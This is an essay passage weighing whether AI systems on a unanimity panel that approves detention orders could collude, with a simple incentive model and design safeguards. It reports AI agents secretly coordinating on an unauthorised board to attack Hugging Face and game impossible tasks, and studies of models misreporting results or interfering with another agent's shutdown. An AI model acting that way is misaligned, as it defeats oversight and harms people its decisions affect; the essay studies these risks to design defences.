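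In the exchange, Yudkowsky conceded that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but he asked what use they would be before stronger ones arrived. A panel could use them to read detention files, which doesn't require superintelligence. But the panel also has to keep pace with the ministry's own AI, so it may eventually need the stronger systems that worry Yudkowsky.

### What the systems could gain from a verdict

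Under a unanimity rule, any system can block an order alone, so the systems would need to conspire only to approve an order that the minister had requested.

Suppose the organiser is campaigning for a law that would switch off all three systems, and each system has a goal that it can pursue only while it is running. Say that her detention is worth 50 to each system. Approving an abusive order has an expected cost of 10, because an inspector may notice and have the developer retrain the system. Let *n* be the number of systems, and let *p* be the chance, in one system's estimate, that any other system will approve. If the others decide independently, approving is worthwhile when

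50 × p^(n − 1) > 10

*p* has to be above 45 per cent with three systems, 67 per cent with five and 84 per cent with ten, which supports Drexler's point about numbers. Yudkowsky argues that very capable systems wouldn't have to guess what the others would do. If each could tell that the others reasoned as it did, *p* would be close to 1, and even ten systems would approve. Copies of one model would find this easiest, since each could use its own answer to predict the others'.

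The argument therefore holds only if the systems have lasting goals, a way to communicate with or predict one another, and something to gain together. Erasing a system's memory between cases doesn't rule out a lasting goal, because training could give the system the same goal every time it runs, just as it could give it a secret loyalty.

Keeping the systems' answers separate closes their most direct channel for collusion. The staple-maker could make an offer because its output was a long, complicated design. A bare yes or no is too short to contain an offer, but written reasons are not, so panel members should not read one another's reasons. It is harder to stop the systems from predicting one another's answers, and a yes or no is easier to predict than a design. But prediction can also discourage collusion. If all three systems nearly always refuse orders like this one, each will expect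 the others to refuse, so it would gain nothing by approving and would risk being retrained.

In most cases the systems would have nothing to gain by siding with one another. Jailing someone who organises bus strikes, for example, wouldn't help any of the systems stay in operation. The exceptions are orders that concern AI, such as detaining a campaigner against it or putting the panel's inspectors under surveillance. A statute could also require a judge's consent for those orders, and could bar the panel from decisions about replacing its own members.

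### One system, a thousand copies

Another objection is that Madison's scheme worked because a would-be ruler can do little alone and has to recruit helpers, and others can notice and resist while that happens. An AI system doesn't need recruits if it can run as a thousand copies that share what they learn.

Even a lasting balance among AI systems might not include humans. One critic compares people in that position to cats, which are good at getting humans to feed them but have no say when owners and vets agree to spay them.

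A thousand copies of Claude would still have only one vote on the panel. Using copies outside the panel is more dangerous. If the police used Claude to summarise the evidence and the ministry used it to draft the order, the same model would then vote on that order. The other two systems could still refuse, but they would be judging a file that Claude had prepared. The statute could bar the ministry from preparing files with any model that sits on the panel.

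Defenders of a Madisonian scheme reply that copies with different experiences would develop different interests. An incident in July 2026 suggests that different tasks, at least, are not enough to stop copies from cooperating. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack and intended each agent to work alone. Instead, many of them contacted one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

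The fullest outside account is by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete properly, so they shared an interest in finding another way to get a passing score.

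OpenAI built all of these agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 per cent were instances of one internal research model and about 5 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also says that two models were involved and that the internal one was mainly responsible. The incident therefore can't show what rival developers' systems, such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, would do together.

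The Hugging Face incident shows how readily copies of an AI system can work together when they have a way to communicate and a common interest. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for what they called the "collective". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because the next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

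However, the agents did not act as a unified group. They got in the way of one another's work, and some ignored requests to pause. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work together. A government could ask developers how much of this training their panel systems had received, since a panel member never needs to work in a team.

Wijk and colleagues' investigation involved far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though the same model had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule out that it had misled them. An inspector might prefer a rival developer's model for such work, but that helps only if models from different developers don't protect one another.

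### Whether models protect other models

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that models sometimes protect other AI systems (Kahn 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. Each model had to assess another AI agent or manage its files, and doing the job faithfully would lead to that agent's shutdown. All seven tried to prevent the shutdown at significant rates, though nobody had asked them to. Some misreported the agent's results or interfered with the shutdown. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that the agent deserved an appeal.

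The models protected agents they had worked well with more than other agents. This comparison was based on past relationships, so it doesn't show whether a model would protect a rival developer's system as readily as one from its own developer.

A later study, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, repeated the experiments with five of the models and confirmed the general pattern, though the rates for Google's Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. It also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a bad assessment. The four models tested this way showed no significant difference in how much they protected humans and AI agents. The behaviour therefore looks more like a general reluctance to harm a colleague than solidarity among machines. That reluctance might help the organiser, although nobody has tested whether it extends to strangers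 in detention files.

Models from different developers also behave differently when another system faces shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, and found three types of response: overriding the decision, refusing on principle and complying fully. One system that does its assigned job is enough to defeat a conspiracy that needs every system on a panel.

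These findings are less worrying for a panel whose verdicts are about people than for mutual auditing, where one AI system's report can determine whether another stays in use.

The closest thing to a test across developers studied persuasion rather than whether models protect one another. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without labels on the participants, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time. When labels said the participants belonged to the model's own family, the rate was 16.4 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. When labels said they were GPT models, the rate fell to 6.9 per cent.

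The models were less likely to accept an answer from a rival family, whereas a conspiracy among rivals would need the opposite. But the effect may have little to do with who built the models. When Soffer and colleagues divided them into meaningless blue and green groups, they adopted the other group's wrong answer only 4.2 per cent of the time. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects.

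Models don't seem to consistently prefer machines to people. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo and Mok (2026) asked eight models how much they trusted algorithms and human experts, and separately had them choose between the two after seeing examples of how each performed. The two methods gave conflicting results.

None of these studies tested whether leading systems from rival developers would jointly approve an abusive order that benefited them all. An inspector could test this with pairs of invented detention files, identical except that in one file of each pair the organiser facing detention campaigns to shut down AI systems. If all three systems approved her detention more often in that version, they might be favouring a common interest. If they didn't, that would be reassuring about today's systems but less so about much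 more capable ones, which Yudkowsky expects to be able to deceive people by choosing how they visibly behave.
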